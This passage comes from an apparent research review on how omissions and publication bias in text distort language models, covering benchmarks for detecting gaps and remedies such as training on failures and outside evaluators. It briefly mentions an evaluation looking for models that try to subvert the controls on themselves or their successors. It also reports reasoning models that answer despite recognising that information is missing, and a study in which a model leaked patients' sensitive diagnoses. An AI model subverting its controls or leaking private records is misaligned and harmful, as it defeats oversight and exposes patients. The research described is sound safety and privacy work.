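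The real distortion may be smaller than in that example. Fezzi separately collected 136 cancer trials whose status became final from December 2025 onwards, whether or not they had posted results, and 74% of them had finished. However, Fezzi excluded trials that were already in the main sample, and these trials differ from that sample in other ways.

The forecasts also reflect the models' memories of particular trials, not only their general expectations. When Fezzi showed them only a trial's design, they gave its exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, so they had clearly memorised many of them. Their memories were biased towards failure. Of the trials that a model recalled as stopped, 30% to 53% had actually finished. These false memories could lower the average forecast even if the model expected most unfamiliar trials to succeed.

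The prompts also revealed some outcomes. For a stopped trial, the registry lists how many patients had enrolled when it stopped, usually far fewer than planned. Fezzi therefore also ran a version without enrolment figures. In that version, GPT-5.5 gave a finished trial a higher probability than a stopped one 84% of the time. For the 136 trials that became final after the model's training text ended, the figure was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

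Fezzi then recalibrated the forecasts with Platt scaling, which uses trials with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts a model's stated probability into a more accurate one. Fezzi fitted the curve on one half of the trials and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. Every model's average forecast rose to about 75%.

The Brier scores in the table improved as well. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the trial finished and 0 if it stopped, so lower is better. Giving every trial a 75.4% chance of finishing would score 0.185. DeepSeek did worse than that before recalibration because it answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Recalibration mostly made those answers less extreme, and it hardly changed how well the models ranked the trials.

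Recalibration adjusts a model's forecasts to match the trials the researcher has. In the example with 1,000 trials, it would raise a nearly correct average from 66% to 75%, because the fitting data would lack the missing trials too. A developer who recalibrated forecasts of experimental success against published papers could therefore add publication bias to a model that did not have it.

### Whether models have inherited publication bias

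Researchers have shown that the literature contains too few null results, and that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Publication bias inherited from the literature would explain GPT-4's error, but so would simulated people who vary too little or are too attentive. Researchers have therefore not shown that language models inherit publication bias. OptimismBench and Fezzi's audit measure other things, so they are not evidence for or against it.

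*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* briefly suggests a more informative comparison. Researchers could measure, for several fields of medicine, how far the share of positive results in journals exceeds the share in trial registries. If models were most overoptimistic in the fields where this gap is largest, publication bias would be a likely cause. If the overoptimism came instead from models simulating people who pay too much attention, it should not follow that pattern. The fields might still differ in other ways, such as how much text exists about them.

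The TESS experiments would allow a more direct test. A researcher could give a model that has had no post-training a description of each of the 221 experiments and ask for the probability of a null result. An average near 22% would match the share of null results among all the experiments, and one near 9% would match the share among those published. This test would not require simulated participants. But a model trained on the paper by Franco and colleagues might repeat its figures, so newer experiments with unpublished results would be better.

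## Tests of whether models notice and interpret gaps

A model that learned from one-sided text could still give sensible answers if it noticed that something was missing and worked out why. Someone reading the example company's 455 incident reports, for instance, might wonder how a company could have so many sprained ankles and so few broken legs. Researchers have mostly studied noticing gaps and explaining them separately, by giving a model an incomplete document and asking it questions.

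### Finding missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the simplest test of whether language models notice gaps. Models receive a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and must list the missing lines. A short computer program could solve all 4,302 tasks, which use poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software on GitHub.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. A model that copied out the whole poem would find every missing line but score only about 18%. With extra time to reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes.

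Models were much better at finding additions than deletions. When the team inserted lines from Harry Potter into the documents, the three models they tested scored almost 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model can spot a line about Hogwarts in a poem without checking the original.

Fu and colleagues think the difficulty comes from attention, which lets a model draw on other parts of its input as it processes each token. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing for the model to attend to. To test this explanation, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line.

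| Model | Average score, gaps unmarked | Average score, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The markers helped all three models considerably, which fits the explanation that attention is the problem. But the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, so they would make the task easier even if that explanation were wrong.

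Some real omissions come with markers, as METR's redactions did, but a doctor who never writes down a suspicion leaves none.

Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long deleted passage is easier to copy out than scattered single lines. If the pattern holds for other kinds of text, small omissions would be the hardest to notice, including the small cuts needed to hide a single fact.

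These scores date from June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. A year later, the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had the same 2025 results at the top, and there appear to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026. A current model that can write and run code could compare the two documents with a program, so the low scores may no longer matter much for this task.

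### Omissions in clinical notes

Readers seldom have a complete original to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic case, in which an AI scribe has drafted a note of a medical consultation and a second model, the judge, checks the note against the transcript. Composo, Fox's company, uses one of the judges tested.

The researchers listed the facts that each transcript established and made sure the note contained them. They then made 500 flawed copies of these notes, removing one fact from 298 and adding or altering a statement in the other 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower than the intact note, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%.

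Eight versions of the judge, which differed in their instructions and in how they answered, ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Two of these versions, run on a Gemini model, scored 95% and 96% for additions and alterations but 55% and 68% for omissions.

In practice a judge sees one note, without an intact copy to compare it with. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well as accuracy made it judge every note more harshly. When it answered yes or no, it flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the complete ones. Neither asking the judge eight times and combining the answers nor having software rewrite the prompt solved this.

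Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions improved accuracy. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether the note contained each one. On notes held back for testing, this method ranked 79% of omission pairs correctly, while the best of the eight judges ranked 53% to 65% correctly across three runs. Giving a simpler judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its accuracy only from 57% to 63%. Most of the improvement therefore came from requiring a separate answer about each fact.

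Even the improved methods missed most omissions. A system that flagged a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, with more room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the false alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2%, although some of these alarms may have flagged real omissions that an earlier review had missed.

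Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted errors. But the task was different, and Fox and colleagues did not test doctors on their own notes.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models review answer keys that contained planted mistakes. The models caught a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one, which a reviewer has to think of unaided. After the researchers adjusted for false alarms on correct keys, the models showed no clear ability to detect missing answers.

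Reasoning can help a model work out what should be present when a simple rule defines it. When Chen and colleagues asked models to pick out every word in a list that met a condition, such as containing a double letter, the models did worse than when they judged the words one at a time. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first almost eliminated this difference. However, no such rule could produce a list of a particular company's past accidents.

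Checking a note against a transcript has a similar limit. It can reveal a drug allergy that the patient mentioned and the scribe left out, but not a suspicion the doctor never voiced.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Sometimes a model has only one document and a question that the document may not answer. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, asked a small Llama model five times what information a passage lacked, selected the most typical reply, and had GPT-4o check whether that information was absent. On 9 of 11 question sets, this method was more accurate than two existing ones at determining whether the passage was sufficient. On questions about BBC articles, it was 78.8% accurate, compared with 66.9% for the better existing method.

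On FaithEval, where every passage lacks the information needed, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 57.6%, so the method wrongly accepted more than 40% of the passages as sufficient. One possible reason is that the researchers let GPT-4o count reasonable inferences as evidence that the information was present, which could lead it to fill real gaps with plausible guesses.

Models can also recognise that something is missing and still give an answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The problems included school mathematics questions with one necessary number removed. The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but often continued and produced an answer. They declined to answer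 unanswerable questions less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison study.

Reasoning training seems to have caused much of this problem, because versions of the same models without it were better at declining. Tsvilodub and colleagues then rewarded several small models for stopping once they had worked out whether anything was missing. This improved their ability to decline by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%. Developers may therefore be able to train a model to act on gaps it already recognises, at least when the gap makes a problem impossible to solve. The training may not help when a pilot has kept an illness off their medical file, because a question about the pilot's health still looks answerable.

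### When absence supports a "no"

When a model notices that a record doesn't mention something, it still has to decide what the omission means. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested this with questions such as whether any paper at a conference, across all its tracks, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. The answer is unknown if the list shows only the top 20 search results, or if it is a complete index of the main track alone, because the question covers the other tracks too.

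A fact's absence from a record supports answering "no" only if the record is complete and its scope covers the whole question. Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of examples that differed only in the record's coverage, with the same question and listed facts. A model that always answered "no" or always answered "unknown" would get half of the examples right, but never both examples in a pair.

The study tested three fairly small models under several kinds of prompt. One kind required the model to describe the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence along with its verdict. Each cell below gives the rate of unjustified "no" answers, then the rate of unnecessary "unknown" answers.

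| Model | Question only | Rule explained | Coverage described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% / 22% | 27% / 13% | 20% / 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% / 12% | 13% / 20% | 13% / 11% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% / 1% | 45% / 5% | 56% / 2% |

When prompted with only the question, all three models were more likely to give an unjustified "no" than an unnecessary "unknown". They did worst when a source's completeness was implied only by its type. In those cases, across four kinds of prompt, they answered correctly for 82% to 100% of complete sources but only 0% to 28% of partial ones. They seem to have treated a source as complete unless something clearly indicated otherwise.

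Asking models what the evidence covered made Haiku and Qwen somewhat more accurate overall than explaining the rule did, but it led Gemma to give more unjustified "no" answers. When a model got the final verdict wrong, its first mistake was most often in describing what the evidence covered, which limits how much asking for that description can help.

The problem persisted when Min and colleagues used real documents, the proceedings of language-technology conferences, and again had Haiku describe the coverage. Haiku correctly answered "unknown" every time the list was complete for only one of the two collections in the question, but only 12% of the time when the list contained only some of the titles from each collection.

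Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, found the opposite error in a test that told models which parts of a record were complete. In one example, the record shows that a piece of software passed its tests but doesn't mention whether anyone approved its release. If the record of approvals is complete, the software has no approval, but otherwise there is no way to tell whether it does.

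Several models were too cautious here. When the record was complete for only some categories and the question was about one of those, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "false" 62% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 57%. When the category was incomplete, both always correctly answered "unknown". In a version where the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, both asked for more information on over 20% of the requests they should have denied.

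Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes on this test, although it had done poorly at finding missing lines in AbsenceBench. A model can evidently apply a stated rule about absence without being good at noticing that something is missing.

The two benchmarks used different models, so their results don't directly conflict. Min and colleagues' implied cases are closer to the problem of hidden facts, because a company's incident file rarely includes an accurate statement of what it omits.

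Both tests also assume that any claim of completeness is honest. Suppose the example company published "a complete list of severe incidents" that contained only the five its managers had written up. A model that followed either test's rules would conclude that there were no other severe incidents. To do better, it would have to consider whether the company had a reason to leave incidents out.

Both benchmarks also allow only cruder answers than people usually need. The absence of a record often changes how likely something is without settling whether it is true, as with the plant that had no published incident. Neither benchmark measures whether a model adjusts its estimate by the right amount.

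### Medical tests that nobody ordered

Hospital data allow a test with probabilities, because the absence of a laboratory result is often informative in itself ("informative missingness"). Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) examined in *Mind the data gap* whether language models can use this information.

Researchers gave ten models the laboratory results of hospital patients 48 hours after admission. The models estimated the probability that each patient would stay longer than seven days, die in hospital or return within 30 days. The researchers sampled 5,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They repeated the study with private records from Columbia University Medical Center, which the models could not have seen in training.

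The MIMIC-IV records covered 29 laboratory measurements. The researchers either left out any test without a recent result or listed it as "not measured during observation window". They tried each format with and without an instruction to consider why tests might be missing and how that could affect the answer, which made four prompts for each patient.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that computes a probability from weighted inputs. Its predictions were more accurate and better calibrated when the inputs included markers for missing tests. In predicting long stays, a missing blood oxygen measurement had the largest weight and was associated with a shorter stay, while a missing bicarbonate test was associated with a longer one.

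The regression could use these patterns because the researchers fitted it to patients whose outcomes they knew. Its weights could capture what usually happened to patients when a doctor skipped a test, even without data on the doctor's reason. Some of the weights may reflect one hospital's routines or chance patterns in the data, and might not work elsewhere.

The language models received no outcomes to learn from, so they had to use general medical knowledge to guess what a missing test meant. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B inferred that doctors hadn't measured a patient's lactate because they didn't suspect severe sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The guess was sensible, but the model had no way to check how doctors at that hospital decide when to order the test.

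The results depended on the model and the outcome. The markers and the instruction each improved GPT-OSS 20B's calibration for long stays, and using both improved it most. The same changes worsened its calibration for deaths. The instruction increased Qwen3 14B's calibration error by more than 50%.

It may seem odd that extra information could make a prediction worse. Kobayashi and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in a model's loss, its penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened, into two parts:

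change in loss = change for a perfect predictor + change in the model's shortfall from perfect

The first part, the change in a perfect predictor's loss, can't be above zero because a perfect predictor can ignore information that doesn't help. The second part, the change in how far the language model falls short of that predictor, can be above zero if the model misinterprets the markers. Suppose the markers would reduce the perfect predictor's loss from 0.30 to 0.27, but the model's shortfall grows from 0.05 to 0.10. The model's total loss then rises from 0.35 to 0.37, even though the markers contain useful information.

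The paper concludes that larger models tend to benefit from the markers and the instruction, while smaller ones can perform worse with them. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the estimated effects of model size was statistically significant in either set of records. The estimates for calibration all suggested that larger models benefit more, but four of the six MIMIC-IV estimates for ranking patients by risk suggested the opposite. The clearest result was that the instruction made predictions of death less well calibrated on average in both sets of records.

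A general instruction to think about missing data is therefore not a reliable remedy, and it would be even riskier where people avoid information on purpose. If a pilot's examiner deliberately never asked about anxiety, a model that had learned to treat missing tests as a sign of good health would misinterpret the pilot's file.

### From the prompt to the training text

In all of these experiments, the prompt helped identify what might be missing. Fu and colleagues supplied the original document, and Fox and colleagues supplied the transcript. Min and colleagues named the item in the question. Kobayashi and colleagues listed the missing tests in some prompts. In the others, a model could compare the results with the tests doctors commonly order.

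A model that answers from what it learned in training has much less information for detecting gaps. It can't compare its training text with a fuller version, and the name of a hidden incident may never have appeared in that text. Fox and colleagues' method of listing facts and checking each one would not help, because the model would have to draw the list from the same incomplete text.

The experiments are more relevant when a model searches for information before it answers. If it searches for accidents at a plant and finds none, it must judge whether its sources would have reported one, which is much the same decision the models faced in Min and colleagues' study. Without a search, it would have to judge whether its training text would have reported an accident, which none of these studies tested.

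A model that can reason about gaps in a prompt might not be able to reason about gaps in its training data, or vice versa. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 worked out hidden facts much better after training on the clues than when it saw some of them in a prompt. Gaps could instead be easier to reason about in a prompt, since a model can reread a document there but not the text it trained on.

Researchers could test whether it does with the example company's 455 reports. They could put the reports in one model's prompt, train a copy of that model on them, and ask both models what share of all incidents were severe. They could then tell both that managers were one tenth as likely to write up a severe incident as a mild one, which would make the correct answer 10%. If only the model with the reports in its prompt raised its answer from about 1% towards 10%, good results on tests like those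 above would be little evidence of how models handle gaps in their training data.

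## Attempts to correct the distortion

An incomplete record can't show what people left out of it, so any correction has to add something from outside, such as the missing cases, a new record, access to a private one, or an assumption about what is missing. Making an assumption takes the least work, but it can be wrong without anyone noticing.

### Training on failures

The obvious remedy for a model trained too heavily on successes is to train it on failures. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, using a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction. The model had already been trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents, which mostly describe reactions that worked. The team then trained it on a narrow family of reactions in which the main difficulty is predicting where on a molecule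 a halogen atom will attach.

They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce successful reactions, with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, a separate program learned to tell successes from failures, and the language model received a reward when it predicted something that looked like a success. The table gives each method's accuracy on successful reactions held back for testing.

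| Successes available | Failures available | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 748 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 748 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning did not improve the model, while learning from failures added almost four percentage points. With 220 successes, fine-tuning worked better. Learning from failures therefore helped when successes were scarce, but most published science has plenty of them.

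The team generated these failures by moving the halogen atom to a wrong position, rather than taking them from laboratory records. They also tried real screening experiments, counting a reaction as failed if its yield was no more than about 1%. With few successes available, the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions 44.1% of the time after reinforcement learning and 42.7% after fine-tuning alone.

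Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy only on reactions that work, so their results don't show whether the model became more realistic about how many reactions fail. Publication bias should make a model underestimate that number.

Developers who want real failures will have trouble finding them. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* notes that chemists still don't publish failed reactions, and recommends incentives and electronic notebooks that store every result in a standard format. Medicine has gone further, because US law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. But Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. The *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine* closed in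 2017 after its publisher concluded that other journals now accepted papers with null results.

An archive that collected only failures could also overcorrect. If an archive added all 38 unpublished null results from the TESS programme to its 106 published experiments, but none of the unpublished successes, null results would make up 33% of it, well above the true share of 22%. A representative archive would have to collect unpublished successes as well.

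*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* recommends labelling each failure by whether the method was flawed, a sound experiment found no effect, or nobody can tell which. These labels would help because a flawed experiment reveals little about whether the hypothesis was true. The paper leaves open how to persuade researchers to do the extra work, or to publish failures that might save a competitor time.

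### Recording whole conversations

AI scribes could close much of the gap between what patients say and what doctors write down. A patient's remark gets into the transcript even if the doctor ignores it. Doctors who use scribes often speak their findings aloud so that the software can include them in the note, although a doctor can say that a patient's ears are normal without having examined them.

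The transcript helps later readers only if somebody keeps it. The scribe's note is much shorter, and Fox and colleagues found that the AI judges they tested were poor at noticing what such notes omitted. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that one scribe company, Nabla, erased the original audio, citing data safety. Erasing the audio protects patients, but it also removes the best evidence of what the note left out.

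People may also say less when they know that software is recording them. Suppose 100 patients drink heavily. Without a software scribe, 60 of them tell the doctor, who writes it down 30% of the time, so 18 cases are recorded. With a scribe, only 40 tell the doctor, but all 40 cases are recorded. The record includes more than twice as many cases, but the doctor hears from 20 fewer heavy drinkers. The patients who no longer mention their drinking are probably those with the most to lose, such as pilots, so the larger record could also be less representative.

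A hospital could measure this effect by using scribes in a random half of visits, then asking all patients in an anonymous questionnaire what they had withheld. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find.

### Confidential reporting

Another approach is to promise people that a report won't be held against them. American aviation has done this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report errors and near misses. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty, though the promise doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database that a developer could use as training text.

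This protection also influences which events people report. A pilot gains protection by reporting that they strayed from an assigned altitude, but not by reporting a confusing checklist. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. A model could therefore learn from the database how near misses happen, but not how often they happen.

The same promise would do little to help the French pilots who hid their anxiety. The FAA can waive a penalty for breaking a rule, but a pilot with an anxiety disorder may lose the medical certificate because of the illness itself. A scheme for these pilots would have to protect their careers, for instance by paying them during treatment and giving them a clear route back to flying.

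### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine records that they won't publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR first wrote private reports, and the companies then approved what it could disclose in a public one.

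The terms for evaluators improved in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only the company's internal report, not the data behind it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can make evaluators more cautious, though, and readers can't tell whether this one did.

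On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't block their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

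A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of this work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

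These projects are narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would offer. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

Evaluators can examine private records and publish their judgment. A language model can learn that judgment from their reports, but other experts can't check it. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the redacted material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

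Once employees of AI companies know that evaluators can read their messages, they might also become as careful about what they write as Google told its staff to be. Interviews can bring out things that nobody wrote down, but only if employees trust that talking to an evaluator won't harm them. Both programmes are voluntary, so a company with more to hide can decline to have one.

### Learning from text that stays private

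A hospital or company might let a model learn from its files without handing them over. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed FlexOlmo for this purpose. Each owner of private text receives a copy of a public model and trains an extra module alongside it, leaving the public part unchanged. The owner then shares the module but not the text. A component called a router selects the modules that process each token. If an owner later withdraws, the developer can remove that owner's module without retraining the rest.

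Shi and colleagues started from a model with seven billion parameters and added seven modules, trained on material such as news, academic papers and computer code. On 31 tasks in 11 groups, the average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4. They describe the overall improvement as 41%, although the increase between these two averages is 24%. Much of the gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and from programming, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2.

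The experiment mostly used public text in place of private files, so it shows that the method can combine separate bodies of text, but not that it can recover hidden facts. The method can draw on a sealed settlement or a confidential medical file, but not on knowledge that nobody wrote down. A module trained on doctors' notes would also lack whatever the doctors left out. Owners of private files choose whether to contribute them, and the company with the worst accident record has the least reason to do so.

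Sharing a module can also reveal some of the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave their models the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked how often the models continued the text almost exactly. The combined model did so for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 0.1% for one not trained on it.

Those percentages would be a poor guide to the risk for medical records. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 American patients. They imagined attackers who knew different things about a patient, had the model write a note about that patient, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

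In the table, 0.5 means the model separated patients with the diagnosis from those without it no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The figures cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
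| Those details and the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Those details, the name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The last row contains only details that an appointment reminder might include. To check whether the model was just guessing from such details, the researchers repeated the test with similar patients whose notes it had never seen. The score for these patients was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV, so the model had learned much of this from the original patients' notes.

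Several of the study's design choices made leaks more likely. The notes still contained names, every patient had at least one of the six diagnoses, and the model was trained on the notes three times. It also had no post-training, which might have taught it to refuse. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how often they would. The amount of copied text also made the danger look greater than it was, because 36% of the words the model reproduced from patients' notes in the appointment test came from standard templates.

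Leaks like these could make medical records even less complete. Doctors who heard that a model could reveal which patients had had abortions would have another reason to keep abortions out of the notes.

Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive text use differential privacy, a training method that strictly limits how much any one record can affect the model, usually by adding random noise. In principle this suits the problem, because a model can learn that 12% of pilots have an anxiety disorder without learning which ones. However, the noise can also hide rare events, and many of the events people conceal are rare.

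### Reweighting and filtering

If nobody can supply the missing cases, researchers can give more weight to the ones they have, as public health researchers do with disease counts. In 2011, Elaine Scallan and colleagues estimated how many Americans catch salmonella. They used surveys and other studies to estimate how often sick people see a doctor, how often doctors order a test, and how often the test detects the bacterium. From these figures, they calculated that there were about 29 infections for every one confirmed by a laboratory.

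Recording rates are harder to find for secrets than for diarrhoea, because most people will tell a researcher whether they saw a doctor about diarrhoea. The French survey suggests multiplying the number of serious anxiety cases in pilots' medical files by about three, but this assumes that the volunteers who answered were honest and resemble other pilots.

Developers already change how often certain text appears in training, usually for other reasons. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 34 European languages and repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times. The example company's severe reports would need more repetition. If a developer included each of the 5 severe reports ten times, the training text would contain 50 severe reports and 450 mild ones, so severe reports would make up the correct share of 10%.

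But reweighting would make the model read about the same five incidents repeatedly. It also assumes that the hidden cases resemble the recorded ones of the same kind. If the managers had recorded broken legs but concealed deaths, the model would learn the right number of severe incidents but get the wrong idea of what they were like. Correcting the model's answers after training avoids the repetition but needs the same ratio. If the answers were recalibrated against an incomplete set of outcomes, they would reflect the gaps in that set, as with the cancer trials.

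Filtering removes some one-sided text. Bergmanis and colleagues blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda, but still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in what remained. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and removed the groups whose keywords were about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The second filter selected documents by subject, so it would also have removed independent Russian reporting on the war. The researchers evidently thought the remaining text in other languages would serve the model better. That may be true for a war that newspapers across Europe cover closely, but the experiment with Persian text suggests that a model may not carry obscure facts from one language to another. The researchers' main tests covered grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge and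 did not measure whether the filter changed what the model believed about Russia or Ukraine.

Filtering can remove added praise, but it can't restore criticism that censors deleted. Suppose there were 50 critical and 50 favourable articles about a leader, and censors removed 40 of the critical ones. A developer could balance the tone by deleting 40 favourable articles, but any scandal reported only in the censored articles would still be missing.

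### Asking people and reconstructing gaps

Some knowledge exists only in people's heads, and a model could ask for it. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, call this "institutional knowledge" and propose a method for deciding when it's worth consulting someone. The model considers several possible actions, such as asking the patient a question, ordering a test or looking something up. It imagines the likely results of each, estimates how much they would reduce its uncertainty, and chooses the action with the highest score:

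score = expected information gain − λ × cost

The number λ sets how much cost matters. The model stops when it is confident enough in an answer. If it runs out of budget first, it gives no diagnosis. In simulated medical cases, this method gathered more useful information at a lower cost than the alternatives.

A language model answered the questions in these simulations, so nobody faced a penalty for answering, whereas a surgeon who has hidden a mistake faces one for answering truthfully. If the surgeon would deny the mistake whether or not it happened, the answer carries no information, however easy it is to ask. A model that assumed the answer would be honest would overestimate the value of asking and then count the denial as evidence that no mistake happened. Cooper and colleagues have the model estimate how reliable a source is, but here that would require information about what the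 surgeon stood to lose.

When there is nobody left to ask, a model can try to reconstruct what happened. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) took this idea from the scholar Saidiya Hartman, who uses carefully limited storytelling to write about enslaved people who barely appear in the archives. They used a collection of Black American and other Black writing that includes interviews and trial transcripts. They chose 156 people who rarely appeared in the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, and made a short timeline of each person's life. They hid one event at a time and asked models to fill it in.

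A program counted an answer as correct if its meaning was similar enough to the real event. GPT-5 scored highest, at 59.7% with its best prompt. Most models did best on basic biographical events and worst on the history of people's ideas. Prompts that encouraged the models to invent things improved the results.

This test is easier than recovering a real secret because the researchers showed the models where the gap was, and because somebody had written down each hidden event, which the researchers needed to score the answers. A model fills such gaps with whatever usually happens to people with similar lives, so if someone concealed an event because it was unusual, the model would tend to produce an innocent version. Sui and colleagues want models to offer historians several possibilities rather than present one as established fact. If a developer put the reconstructions into training text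 without labelling them, later models could learn them as if they were records.

### Silence that protects people

Some gaps should be left unfilled. Omitting a patient's immigration status from a medical chart may protect the patient from deportation, and omitting a witness's name from a record may keep the witness alive. Developers also have good reason to filter instructions for making a pathogen from training data, even though the model then learns less biology.

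Keeping some details secret can also improve the record. NASA leaves pilots' names out of its database of reported mistakes, and it would probably lose most of the reports if it published the names.

People who want fewer gaps can argue that a model seldom needs the protected details. Estimating how reliable a pilot's clean medical file is, for example, requires the rate at which pilots hide illnesses but not their names. Researchers can often publish such a rate without exposing anyone. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner introduced a method that lets researchers estimate a rate without learning any individual's true answer.

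In one version, each of 1,000 pilots privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails say honestly whether they have an anxiety disorder. About 500 pilots will say "yes" because of the coin. If 560 say "yes" in total, about 60 of the other 500 have the disorder, or 12%. A "yes" doesn't show whether the pilot who gave it has the disorder. The estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, compared with two if all 1,000 pilots had answered a direct question honestly.

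Aggregate figures can still expose people when the group is small. If a village clinic reports one patient with HIV, the neighbours may guess who it is, so the US agency that runs Medicare generally doesn't allow patient counts between 1 and 10 to be published. Aggregate figures can also harm large groups, since a high count of undocumented patients could draw immigration officers to a hospital. When the secret belongs to a single company, the company may want to hide the aggregate figure itself.

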